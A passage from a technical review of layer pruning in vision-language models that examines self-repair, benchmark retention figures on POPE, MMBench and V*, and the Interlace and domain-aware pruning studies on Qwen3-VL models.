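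Their results also support the case for redundancy, because they show that a poor ranking of layers can make a model look less redundant than it is. When they ranked layers by the measured loss in accuracy instead, Llama 3 8B stayed above 75 per cent on HellaSwag with 22 per cent of its layers removed. Gromov and colleagues had found that performance on that test fell with any amount of pruning.

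*SimDiff* (2026), which studies text-only models, combines cosine similarity with two measures of how much a layer transforms its input. One of these measures is sensitive to outliers and is meant to identify layers that make decisive corrections. Llama 2 7B kept over 91 per cent of its performance after the method pruned a quarter of the model.

Robot models that process camera images provide similar evidence. Lin and colleagues measured how alike neighbouring layers were with CKA, which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Layer 6 of StarVLA scored 0.9986 out of 1, so CKA ranked it first for deletion. But bypassing that layer changed the robot's actions a great deal, and deleting it took the success rate below 90 per cent. They then compared the size of the change right after a bypassed layer with its size where the model reads out the action. The change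 at the readout was the better predictor of the effect on the action. It tracked that effect even after they controlled for the initial change, with partial correlations between 0.66 and 0.86, while the initial change was only weakly related to the effect once they controlled for the change at the readout.

The main critique specific to vision-language models comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* that a layer can resemble its neighbours and still link two stages of processing, such as encoding visual detail and relating it to the words of the prompt. Their method treats the token vectors at each layer as a cloud of points, connects each point to its 15 nearest neighbours, and tracks which clusters and loops persist through the layers. It prunes layers whose structures largely persist elsewhere in the model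 and keeps layers that introduce new structures.

Zheng and colleagues report that Short-LVLM retains 91.6 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT's performance at 50 per cent pruning, against 87.4 per cent for LLM-Streamline, a similarity-based method. For VideoLLaMA2 at 60 per cent pruning, they report 96.7 against 86.5 per cent. This second comparison is doubtful, because the nine listed scores average about 98.2 per cent of the intact model's for Short-LVLM and about 94.6 per cent for LLM-Streamline, a gap closer to four points than to ten. They also did not delete the supposed bridge layers one by one, so their scores support the method as a way of choosing layers but are only indirect evidence that the layers it keeps are bridges.

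### When two layers each look idle

Hinostroza and colleagues recommend replacing the cosine with the drop in accuracy after a layer is removed, both for pruning and for working out what layers do. This is clearly an improvement for pruning, since it measures the outcome that matters. But the drop in accuracy has a weakness as a guide to what layers do in the intact model, as a small example shows.

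Suppose someone shows a model a picture of a green banana and asks what colour it is. Layers A and B each carry evidence from the picture, and each adds 2 to the margin of "green" over "yellow". A language prior, the tendency to give the answer that the words alone make likely, subtracts 1. The model outputs "green" when the margin is above zero.

| Model | From A | From B | From the prior | Margin | Answer |
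|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 | Green |
| Without A | 0 | +2 | −1 | +1 | Green |
| Without B | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 | Green |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Yellow |

The only evidence for "green" comes from these two layers. The model still answers correctly if either one is removed, but it answers incorrectly if both are removed. Each layer therefore has a visual role, although tests that remove one layer at a time would suggest that neither matters.

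If the margin in this example is a difference in logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities) and there are only two possible answers, the intact model gives "green" a probability of 95 per cent. Removing either A or B lowers it to 73 per cent. Measuring probabilities would therefore reveal the effect of removing either layer, whereas measuring accuracy would show no effect until both were removed.

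Lin and colleagues tested pairs of layers in three robot models. In 93.8 to 98.8 per cent of the pairs, bypassing both layers changed the action by less than the sum of the two separate changes. This is compatible with the banana example, where the margin falls by 2 for each layer and by 4 for both, and only the answer changes abruptly. It is also not evidence that one layer compensates for another, because the changes are vectors, and the sum of two vectors that point in different directions is always shorter than their lengths added together.

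### How an answer survives a deletion

In the banana example, layer B adds 2 whether or not layer A is present. Deleting A leaves the answer unchanged because there was more evidence than the answer required. This is the simplest kind of compensation, in which nothing else in the model changes to make up for the missing layer. Deleting A still shrinks the margin, and deleting both layers also lowers accuracy.

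A second kind is self-repair, in which later layers change their output after a removal. If B adds 3 instead of 2 once A is gone, the margin falls only from 3 to 2. Even an experimenter who measured margins would underestimate A's contribution by half. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters that completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer or one feed-forward network with its output on a different prompt. They then measured how much every other layer directly raised or lowered the score of the word that the intact model preferred.

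In the examples where McGrath and colleagues replaced attention, a later attention layer contributed more and made up for part of the loss. Some later feed-forward networks, which normally lowered the score, also lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct contribution was larger than the damage from replacing it. If later layers had not reacted, one would expect the damage to be at least as large as the contribution. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence from their individual examples largely anecdotal, and the experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt. They also replaced attention and feed-forward networks separately, whereas layer pruning removes both at once.

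Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested the idea on ordinary text and on smaller components. They worked with individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in several text-only models. For each head they compared two numbers: the change in the head's direct effect on the correct next word, and the change in that word's final logit. Self-repair is the difference between them:

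self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In Pythia-1B, many heads showed self-repair on average over a million tokens. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from negligible to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. Later layers therefore don't restore a fixed percentage of what a head contributes, even in these models.

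Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of the repair to a third process, which needs no change in what any layer computes. Before a model turns its final state into logits, a normalisation step divides that state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a contribution often shortens the state. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more. With S for the divisor before the removal and S′ for the divisor after it, the change in the logit is

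(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in the divisor has offset more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 90.66 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from another text, and for all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Deleting a layer also sets its contribution to zero, so normalisation may matter a good deal in pruning experiments.

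The final normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor. This can hide a loss from someone who measures logits or probabilities, but it cannot change which answer ranks first, so it cannot correct a benchmark answer that would otherwise be wrong. Normalisation steps earlier in the decoder can change the answer, because they alter the input to later layers.

Nobody appears to have measured self-repair in a vision-language model, though the method used on text-only models would be easy to apply. Researchers could record how much each layer contributes to the margin between two answers about an image, delete one layer, and then record the other layers' contributions again. Repeating this with a different image would help separate visual evidence from the language prior. For now, the text-only studies give us good reason to expect some self-repair in these decoders, but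 we can't use them to estimate how much of it involves the image.

### Whether compensation is just redundancy

A defender of the redundancy reading could accept all of this and reply that compensation is what redundancy means. If the rest of the model can still answer correctly without layer A, the model has more capacity than the task requires, and it makes no practical difference whether the spare capacity was already active or became active after the deletion.

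This is correct as a description of the whole system. A model that compensates for a missing layer is redundant in the same sense as an aircraft that can fly on one of its two engines. But being able to fly on one engine does not show that the other was idle before it failed. The same reasoning would apply to either engine, which would imply that both were idle. In the banana example, too, A and B can't both be idle, since the model needs at least one of them to answer correctly.

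Now suppose the picture is blurred, so that A and B each add only 0.8 to the margin. The intact model still answers correctly, with a margin of 0.6. Without A, the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. A layer that the model can do without on clear pictures may therefore be necessary on difficult ones. A benchmark made up mostly of clear pictures would not reveal this.

Some layers may still contribute almost nothing visual on a given task, and removal experiments could provide good evidence of this. Accuracy and margins would both have to stay nearly the same, later layers would have to show no sign of compensating for the loss, and deleting the layer together with others would have to do no more harm than deleting the others alone. The Short-LVLM results meet none of these conditions, because Ma and colleagues set out to compress models and report benchmark scores. The results do show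 that LLaVA-1.5-7B can lose a fifth of its layers, all from its deeper half, and keep about 96 per cent of its performance on two tests without any repair.

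## Dropping a quarter of the layers of Qwen3-VL: what benchmark scores fail to register

A pruned model that keeps 96 per cent of its performance on two tests may have lost far more on a third. In *INTERLACE*, Madinei, Solgi and colleagues (2025) deleted nine of the 36 decoder layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and ran the shortened model on twelve benchmarks. It kept 99.5 per cent of its original score on POPE, which tests for object hallucination, but 81.8 per cent on V*, which asks about small details in high-resolution photographs.

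### Drop one layer, train one, freeze one

The method, Interlace, works on groups of three consecutive layers:

1. Run about 24,000 training samples through the intact model. For every possible triplet of consecutive layers, compute the average cosine between the vectors that enter the first layer and the vectors that leave the third. Compute the same cosine for each layer alone.
2. Take the triplet with the highest cosine, then the next highest that shares no layer with it, and continue until there is one triplet for each layer to be removed.
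3. In each triplet, delete whichever of the first two layers has the higher cosine. Mark the other for training and freeze the third.
4. Train the marked layers for one epoch on 1 per cent of FineVision, a collection of 24 million samples for training vision-language models.

To remove 25 per cent of the layers, Interlace deletes nine, trains nine and keeps 18 frozen. The third layer of each triplet always survives, so no two deleted layers are neighbours. Madinei and colleagues argue that the frozen layers act as anchors, because the trained layers have to produce vectors that the frozen ones can already use. The training takes about six hours. Because of this training, the scores are only indirect evidence of what the deleted layers did in the original model.

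The table gives results for seven of the twelve benchmarks. The third column is a control, in which Madinei and colleagues trained the last nine layers of the full model on the same data without removing any layers.

| Benchmark | Intact | Trained, nothing removed | Nine layers removed, then trained | Retention against intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 99.5% |
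| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 82.9 | 81.4 | 74.5 | 89.7% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 71.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 87.2% |
| HRBench4K (high-resolution detail) | 78.9 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 84.0% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 94.2 | 92.1 | 78.7 | 83.5% |
| MMBench (broad multiple choice) | 85.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 | 83.0% |
| V* (small details) | 86.4 | 82.7 | 70.7 | 81.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 84.3 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 86.1% |

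POPE is the outlier. The pruned model lost between 10 and 18 per cent of its score on each of the other eleven benchmarks, and without POPE the average retention would be 84.9 per cent. POPE affects the paper's comparison of abilities more than it affects this average. Madinei and colleagues group POPE with MMBench and RealWorldQA as general visual questions, and this group kept 89.9 per cent of its score, more than any other, while fine perception kept 82.6 per cent. They infer that higher-level reasoning survives pruning better than low-level perception. But MMBench and RealWorldQA alone average 85.1 per cent, which is below the 86.8 per cent for text and charts, and ScienceQA lost about as much as V*. The evidence that fine perception suffers more than other abilities is therefore fairly weak, much weaker than the evidence that a loss visible on almost every other benchmark does not show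 up on POPE.

### Two averages and a control

The paper's abstract gives the average retention as 88.9 per cent instead of 86.1 because it uses a different comparison. Madinei and colleagues got 86.1 per cent by comparing the pruned model with the untouched one and letting both write up to 16,384 tokens, which leaves room for long reasoning. They got 88.9 per cent by capping every answer at 50 tokens and comparing the pruned model, which averaged 71.6, with the trained but unpruned control, which averaged 80.5. The untouched model averaged 77.8 under the same cap, so retention against it would be 92.0 per cent.

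One table in the supplement to the conference version of *INTERLACE* lists 88.9 per cent as the result against the untouched model with long reasoning. This conflicts with the other tables and is probably a labelling error. For someone deciding whether to replace the original model with the pruned one, 86.1 per cent is the more useful figure.

Another weakness is that Madinei and colleagues took the intact model's scores on eight benchmarks, including MMBench, V* and HRBench4K, from its technical report, though they measured its POPE score themselves. Some of the apparent loss on V* could therefore come from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Those differences probably don't explain all of the loss, because the average for fine perception still fell from 76.5 to 64.9 in the comparison with the 50-token cap, where Madinei and colleagues presumably ran every model.

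The control helps separate the effect of removing layers from the effect of training. With long reasoning allowed, training alone lowered the average from 84.3 to 81.6. It lowered the V* score by 3.7 points, about a quarter of the pruned model's total loss, and the HRBench4K score by 4.0 points, about a third. These shares are rough because the control trained the last nine layers, whereas Interlace trained nine layers spread through the model. Still, most of the loss on both tests seems to come from the missing layers.

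Under the 50-token cap, the same training raised the full model's score on ScienceQA from 75.2 to 91.7 and its score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, from 69.9 to 83.0. The model had already scored 94.2 and 85.7 on these tests without the cap, so it could answer most of the questions before the training. Madinei and colleagues suggest that the training taught it to answer more concisely. A benchmark score can therefore change by 10 points or more for reasons that have little to do with vision. The full model's score on POPE stayed between 88.0 and 88.3 with or without the cap, and with or without the training.

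### Why POPE can stay level

In POPE, the model answers yes or no to questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. The most common version, as described in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), uses 500 photographs from the COCO dataset, with six questions about each. Three questions name objects that are present and three name absent ones, all from a list of 80 categories. The three variants differ only in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph.

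To answer a POPE question, a model has to recognise a kind of object somewhere in the scene. It doesn't have to count objects, find their exact position or read a sign, so deleting layers could impair these abilities without changing the POPE score.

The labels also limit what the score can measure. When Neuhaus and Hein checked them by hand, 9.3 per cent of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were ambiguous, for example where a teddy bear counted as a bear. Among the "no" labels, 1.7 per cent were wrong and 4.3 per cent ambiguous. A person who answered every clear question correctly would therefore score between about 85.5 and 94.5 per cent, depending on how they answered the ambiguous ones. The intact and pruned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B both fall in this range, so better vision could raise their scores only a little, even though both may still make real mistakes.

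Results for other models are consistent with this. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models and report F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds. Averaged over the three variants, Ovis2-1B, with about a billion parameters, scored 88.8 per cent, and InternVL2.5-78B, with 78 billion, scored 88.7. If a model nearly 80 times larger scores no higher on the test, it is not very surprising that a model can lose a quarter of its layers without its score falling.

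Models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. InternVL2.5-26B and Ovis2-8B scored 90.1 and 90.0, but InternVL2.5-26B reported an absent object about 217 times in 1,500 questions and Ovis2-8B only 76 times. Their scores were close because Ovis2-8B missed more of the objects that were there. A pruned model could likewise start to report more absent objects without any change in its score, even though the benchmark is meant to test for hallucination.

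Shukor and Cord's experiment on individual weights is an even clearer case. When they removed half of LLaVA-1.5's weights without retraining it, its accuracy rose from 85.96 to 87.22 on POPE but fell from 61.96 to 51.15 on GQA and from 58.20 to 46.64 on TextVQA. The higher POPE score does not mean that the removed weights had been impairing the model's vision. Some damage does lower POPE accuracy, which fell to 78.28 when Shukor and Cord chose the weights by their activity on text tokens alone.

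The Qwen3-VL result supports the redundancy reading on one narrow point. After brief training, the model identifies whether a common object is in a photograph about as well without those nine layers as with them, as far as POPE can measure. One epoch on 240,000 samples is probably too little to have trained this ability from scratch.

### Adjacent and spaced layers

Madinei and colleagues also removed nine layers in other ways. In one version, they deleted nine consecutive layers with high cosine similarity and trained the nine layers that followed. In another, they chose both the deleted and the trained layers at random. They kept the data and the length of training the same.

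| Layers removed | POPE | MMBench | V* | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 84.3 |
| Nine, spaced by Interlace | 87.7 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Nine, at random | 85.8 | 53.0 | 50.3 | 62.1 |
| Nine, consecutive | 75.8 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 47.9 |

All three pruned models lack a quarter of their layers, but their averages differ by almost 25 points. A statement such as "the model keeps 86 per cent of its performance without a quarter of its layers" therefore holds only for a particular set of layers and way of training the rest. Nor can the loss be divided among the layers. Spaced removal lowers the average by 11.6 points, or 1.3 points per layer, while consecutive removal lowers it by 36.4 points, or 4.0 per layer. Both methods remove layers with high cosines, which peak around layers 15 to 25, so some layers probably belong to both sets and would account for 1.3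 points each in one experiment and 4.0 in the other.

The difference may arise because each layer adds to the residual stream. After a nine-layer gap, the next layer receives vectors that lack nine contributions at once. When the gaps are one layer wide, a surviving layer follows each gap and can make up for some of the loss before the next one. Madinei and colleagues instead emphasise training, which they say becomes unstable when the layers being trained form a solid block. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the consecutive version puts both the deleted and the trained layers in blocks, and they do not report scores for the three models before training.

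Removing adjacent layers isn't always so harmful. After retraining, the robot model OpenVLA-OFT did well without layers 4 to 11. The choice of layers matters as well as their spacing. In a simpler variant, Madinei and colleagues ignored triplets, deleted the nine layers with the highest individual cosines and trained the layer after each. This version averaged 71.7, almost as good as the full method and well above the random choice, so the cosine is evidently of some use in choosing layers.

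A benchmark score can be higher after more layers are deleted. Interlace selects triplets in a fixed order, so the nine layers it deletes at 25 per cent include the seven it deletes at 20 per cent. Yet retention on TextVQA was 81.3 per cent with seven layers deleted and 89.7 per cent with nine. Interlace also trains two more layers at the higher ratio, and results from single training runs vary somewhat by chance, so the difference does not show that the two extra layers had been harming the model's ability to read.

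### What a guessing model would score

Raw retention gives a pruned model credit for answers it could have guessed. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing score from both the pruned and the intact score:

retention above chance = (pruned score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

The model without nine consecutive layers scored 75.8 on POPE, or 86 per cent of the full model's 88.0. Guessing would score 50, so the model kept 25.8 of the full model's 38.0 points above chance, or 68 per cent. Correcting for chance changes almost nothing for the model that Interlace pruned, which kept 37.7 of the 38.0 points, or 99 per cent.

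The correction assumes a balanced test. Madinei and colleagues do not name the variant of POPE they used, but Neuhaus and Hein report that each of the three variants has 1,500 questions labelled "yes" and 1,500 labelled "no", so chance accuracy is 50 per cent on all of them.

It is less certain that the scores are accuracy, because Madinei and colleagues do not name the metric and Neuhaus and Hein call F1 the main metric for POPE. If they are F1 scores, a model that always answers "yes" would get 66.7 per cent, because half of its answers would be right and it would find every object that is present. The intact model beats this score by 21.3 points and the model without nine consecutive layers beats it by 9.1, so only 43 per cent of the lead remains. On either metric, raw retention understates the damage.

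The same correction makes the measured loss on fine perception larger. If guessing gave 25 per cent on V*, as it would with four options per question, the Interlace model's retention there would fall from 82 to 74 per cent, and the gap in retention between POPE and V* would grow from about 18 points to 25.

### How to read 8.3 per cent on MMBench

The model without nine consecutive layers scored 8.3 per cent on MMBench. That is much worse than guessing if Madinei and colleagues asked each question once, but better than guessing if they used CircularEval, the method Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) use in *MMBench*. In CircularEval, the model is given a four-option question four times, with the options moved round by one place each time, and gets credit only if it picks the right option every time. A model that guesses afresh each time would pass (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4 per cent, of such questions,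 and a model that always answers "A" would pass none. Chance is a little higher on the whole test because some questions have only two or three options.

CircularEval greatly lowers the scores of weak models. OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, scored 36.7 per cent when Liu and colleagues asked each question once, but 2.6 per cent with CircularEval.

Madinei and colleagues ran their benchmarks with *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit that offers circular scoring as an option. They report only that they followed the standard protocol for each benchmark, which for MMBench is probably CircularEval. If so, 8.3 per cent is a few points above guessing. If they asked each question only once, it would be far below guessing, most likely because the model mostly gave answers the toolkit could not use.

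Circular scoring also exaggerates differences. If a model picks the right option with probability p each time, independently, it passes a four-option question with probability p⁴. Scores of 8.3, 53.0 and 70.5 per cent would then correspond to values of p of about 54, 85 and 92 per cent, and the intact model's score of 85.0 per cent to about 96 per cent. Real answers to the same question are not independent. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 73.7 per cent right when Liu and colleagues asked each question once, which would predict a circular score of about 30 per cent, but it scored 62.5. Even so, a model whose score falls from 85.0 to 8.3 may have lost less than nine tenths of its ability to see. Part of the fall may come from inconsistent answers, for instance because the model favours one answer letter.

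The two tests' scoring therefore distorts the comparison in opposite directions. The same damaged model keeps 86 per cent of its original score on POPE and 10 per cent on MMBench, and neither percentage measures how much visual processing is left.

### Questions that need no image

A model can also answer some questions about an image without using the image, by relying on clues in the wording or on general knowledge. These questions raise retention because a pruned model can still answer them after losing some of its visual ability.

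Liu and colleagues tried to keep questions that need no image out of MMBench. They gave every question to several text-only language models. If more than half of the models answered correctly, a person checked the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. In the version they released in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.9 per cent from the text alone under circular scoring. MMBench is therefore unlikely to contain enough of these questions to hide losses. Losses could still reflect weaker reasoning or worse handling of the answer options.

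The wording of POPE's questions gives few clues to the answer, but the name of the object can help. When the absent objects are chosen at random, a model could beat chance by answering "yes" for common objects, such as people and chairs, and "no" for rarer ones. This strategy would do worse when the absent objects are also common. The 50 per cent used above is therefore the score for pure guessing, and a model with good general knowledge but no image might score somewhat higher or lower.

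On other benchmarks, the text alone can account for most of the score. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, the intact LLaVA could get three quarters of its average score from the text of the questions alone. Subtracting the text-only averages from the averages with images gives the gain from the images, before and after mild thinning of the layers:

| LLaVA | With images | Text only | Gain from the images |
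|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 53.70 | 40.30 | 13.40 |
| Thinned | 48.80 | 38.87 | 9.93 |
| Retention | 91% | 96% | 74% |

The usual retention figure is 91 per cent, but the model keeps only 74 per cent of what the images added to its score. The overall figure is higher because the text-only part of the score hardly fell. The gain from the images is an incomplete measure of visual processing, because a model may use the image for a question it could also have answered from the text. It is still a much closer measure than the overall score, and it takes only one more run of the benchmark, without the images. Madinei and colleagues do not report such a run for Qwen3-VL, so the share of its 86.1 per cent that depends on the images remains unknown.

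## The same missing layers on mathematics, charts and scenes: the 2026 study by Khaki and colleagues

A layer that a model can do without on one kind of task may be necessary on another. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra tested this in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* on two smaller models related to Qwen3-VL-8B, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. They removed layers, fine-tuned the pruned models and evaluated them on seven benchmarks. According to their tables, one pruned model gained 2 points on everyday scenes and lost 47 on charts. The fine-tuning caused the loss on charts, but a large gap between mathematics and most other tasks is real.

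### Ranking layers by subject

The ranking uses the same averaged cosine as Block Influence. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra computed it separately for two kinds of prompt. In 5,000 runs, the model received a picture of a mathematical problem and had to solve it step by step, give only the answer, rephrase it, turn it into equations, or judge whether it looked solvable. In another 4,000, it had to caption an image, list the objects in it, count them, or identify the most prominent one.

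Each set of prompts gives every layer a score. The authors standardised the scores within each set and derived three rankings. The mathematics ranking deletes the layers that change their input least on mathematical prompts, and so is meant to protect mathematics. The non-mathematics ranking does the same with the other prompts. The mixed ranking combines the two scores:

R = 0.7 × (non-mathematics score) + 0.3 × (mathematics score)

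Three of the five mathematical prompts do not ask for a solution, so the mathematics score partly reflects reading and rewording.

Khaki and colleagues removed 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the middle layers. In a stack of about thirty layers, the smallest cut is about three layers. For comparison, they also chose layers to remove at random, with their own version of Interlace, and with CKA, which they estimated from only nine averaged vectors, one for each type of prompt.

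Every pruned model then went through one round of fine-tuning on 200,000 examples. Half came from Snapask, a private collection of homework photographs with solutions by GPT-4o, and half from LLaVA-OneVision, a general set of image instructions. (An appendix instead describes the mixture as mostly general data, without examples like Snapask's.)

### One row, two baselines

The table gives results for the 2B model with 10 per cent of its middle layers removed according to the non-mathematics ranking. NuminaMath consists of difficult problems, some from competitions, which Khaki and colleagues converted from text to images. On Snapask, GPT-5 compared the model's answers with reference solutions that GPT-4o had written, so the score partly measures agreement with another model.

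| Benchmark | Untouched | Fine-tuned, nothing removed | 10% removed, then fine-tuned | Change from untouched | Change from fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapask (homework photographs) | 40.47 | 32.83 | 24.69 | −15.78 | −8.14 |
| NuminaMath (difficult problems) | 63.45 | 52.61 | 39.96 | −23.49 | −12.65 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 79.72 | 32.60 | 32.68 | −47.04 | +0.08 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (general instructions) | 59.12 | 62.00 | 60.76 | +1.64 | −1.24 |
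| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 65.23 | 66.93 | 67.45 | +2.22 | +0.52 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 86.47 | 87.80 | 87.31 | +0.84 | −0.49 |
| V* (small details) | 78.01 | 78.01 | 76.96 | −1.05 | −1.05 |

The main tables of *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* give score changes from the original model. The last column here uses the scores of the fine-tuned but unpruned model, which are in the paper's supplement. Fine-tuning alone took ChartQA from 79.72 to 32.60, and removing the layers made no further difference. Fine-tuning also accounts for the apparent gains on LLaVA-OneVision and ScienceQA, which become small losses when the pruned model is compared with the fine-tuned one. The gain on RealWorldQA shrinks to half a point, or four questions out of 765, so this result adds little to other reports of tasks that improve when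 a layer is removed.

Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra acknowledge that fine-tuning caused the drop on ChartQA and attribute it to a mismatch between their training data and the benchmark. The way the model phrases its answers may also contribute, since a tuned model that writes out a solution when the benchmark expects a single number could score badly even if it reads the chart well.

This makes ChartQA a weak test of the pruned models. With 40 per cent of the layers removed using the same ranking, the 2B model kept 81 per cent of the control's score on ChartQA, compared with 70 per cent on V* and 12 per cent on Snapask. It would be surprising if chart reading were so much more robust to pruning than the other tasks, since Madinei and colleagues found that losses on text and charts were similar to those on other tasks. The zero in the last column removes the evidence for a large loss on charts,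 but it is weak evidence that the missing layers played no part in reading them.

After the correction, the losses on mathematics shrink to about 8 and 13 points. With 2,540 Snapask questions and 500 NuminaMath problems, neither loss is likely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, although each score comes from a single training run. Khaki and colleagues do not report scores for pruned models before fine-tuning, so the immediate damage from pruning could have been much larger.

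### Fine detail without a quarter of the layers

The contrast is sharper in the 4B model. With 25 per cent of its middle layers removed according to the mathematics ranking, it scored 82.72 on V*, while the fine-tuned control scored 82.20. It lost less than 2 points on ScienceQA and RealWorldQA. Its score fell from 44.96 to 15.98 on Snapask and from 64.06 to 25.70 on NuminaMath.

The V* result is decent evidence for the redundancy reading. Fine-tuning barely changed the unpruned model's score, and the shortened model did as well as the full one. With only 191 questions, though, the test could miss a loss of a few points. The result also depends on which layers are removed. At the same budget, Khaki and colleagues' version of Interlace left the 4B model with a V* score of 59.16. Madinei and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, and its V* score fell by almost 16 points. The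 loss of fine perception in that experiment may therefore be due more to the choice of layers than to their number.

The gap between V* and Snapask could come from the number of steps in a problem, even if the same layers serve every subject. V* and ScienceQA offer a choice of answers, and the model can often respond in a word. A homework problem may take many steps, each of which can go wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the intact model gets each right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The model then solves 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, of the problems. If pruning lowers the probability to 0.90 per step, it solves only 35 per cent. On a question with one step, the same damage would lower the score from 97 to 90 per cent.

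### How the result depends on the budget

Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra divide their results into three regimes. Below 15 per cent, the choice of layers matters most. Between 15 and 32 per cent, the methods converge as damage accumulates. From 32 to 40 per cent, the main concern is avoiding long gaps in the stack, which should favour Interlace. They tested only one budget in each regime, so they did not measure where the boundaries at 15 and 32 per cent lie.

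The scores only partly support this scheme. The next table gives the gap in points between the best and worst of the six methods.

| Benchmark and model | 10% removed | 25% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapask, 2B | 12.2 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Snapask, 4B | 11.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| ScienceQA, 2B | 17.7 | 17.0 | 22.2 |
| ScienceQA, 4B | 7.0 | 30.3 | 31.1 |

The methods' scores converge on Snapask, but in the 2B model this is mostly because every method has failed, with all six scoring below 5 at 40 per cent. On ScienceQA in the 4B model, the scores diverge instead, and the choice of layers matters most at the larger budgets. At 40 per cent, Interlace has the best score in three of fourteen comparisons, all in the 4B model, so spacing does not dominate there. The study's version of Interlace ranks layers from the same nine averaged vectors as CKA, so these scores may understate how well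 the original performs.

The effect of the budget also differs between benchmarks. With the mathematics ranking, the 4B model scored 81.15 on V* after losing 10 per cent of the layers, 82.72 after 25 per cent and 70.16 after 40 per cent. On Snapask, removing the first 10 per cent already lowered the score by 9 points. Because the ranking is fixed, each larger set of removed layers contains the smaller ones. The model may therefore have come to depend on the last layers removed only because the others were already gone, as with the second of the two layers in the green banana example. The drop on V* at 40 per cent does not show that those last layers are the ones that process fine detail.

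### Which depths mathematics needs

Khaki and colleagues conclude from their cosine measurements that mathematical prompts engage middle-to-late layers more, while other prompts rely more on early-to-middle ones. Yet at small budgets, their mathematics ranking mostly deletes late layers. This seems contradictory, because the ranking should keep the layers that do the most on mathematical prompts.

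The two findings can both be true because one compares subjects and the other compares layers. Suppose layer 22 has a cosine of 0.97 on mathematical prompts and 0.99 on others, while layer 10 has 0.90 on both. Layer 22 changes its input more on mathematics than on other subjects, but still less than layer 10 does, so it comes before layer 10 in the mathematics ranking for deletion. If late layers are important for mathematics despite these small changes, pruning by this ranking would remove some layers that should be kept.

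The scores allow a rough test, because pruning by CKA removed mostly early layers. The table shows how the scores changed from the fine-tuned control when 10 per cent of the layers were removed.

| Model and method | Depth mostly removed | Snapask | NuminaMath | ScienceQA | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, mathematics ranking | Late | −4.7 | −8.4 | +0.4 | −3.7 |
| 2B, CKA | Early | −16.9 | −22.1 | −13.7 | −15.2 |
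| 4B, mathematics ranking | Late | −9.1 | −11.7 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| 4B, CKA | Early | −4.7 | −1.6 | −7.0 | +0.5 |

The 4B model's results fit Khaki and colleagues' interpretation fairly well. Removing late layers hurt mathematics more than science questions, and removing early layers did the reverse. V* is an exception, because its scores held up after either removal. In the 2B model, removing early layers did more harm than removing late ones on every test, including mathematics, though late layers may still matter somewhat more for mathematics than for science. The interpretation therefore has some support in one model but can't serve as a general account of what early and late layers do.

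The 4B result is also evidence against the ranking method. With 10 per cent of layers deleted, CKA and even random deletion did better than all three of the paper's rankings on both mathematics tests.

The layers that matter for mathematics also seem to vary among text-only models. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three such models. Arithmetic errors became frequent when they removed deeper layers from Qwen 2.5 or middle layers from Llama 3.1, while some early Qwen layers could be removed with little effect. Qwen3-VL's decoder comes from a later Qwen generation, so its need for late layers in mathematics may come from the language model. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing early layers from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on MathQA, a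 multiple-choice test, by up to 6 points, and middle layers mattered too.

### Reading the problem or solving it

To solve a photographed homework problem, a model has to read the symbols and diagrams and then do the mathematics. Damage to either ability lowers the score, so the losses on Snapask and NuminaMath do not show that the missing layers had a visual role.

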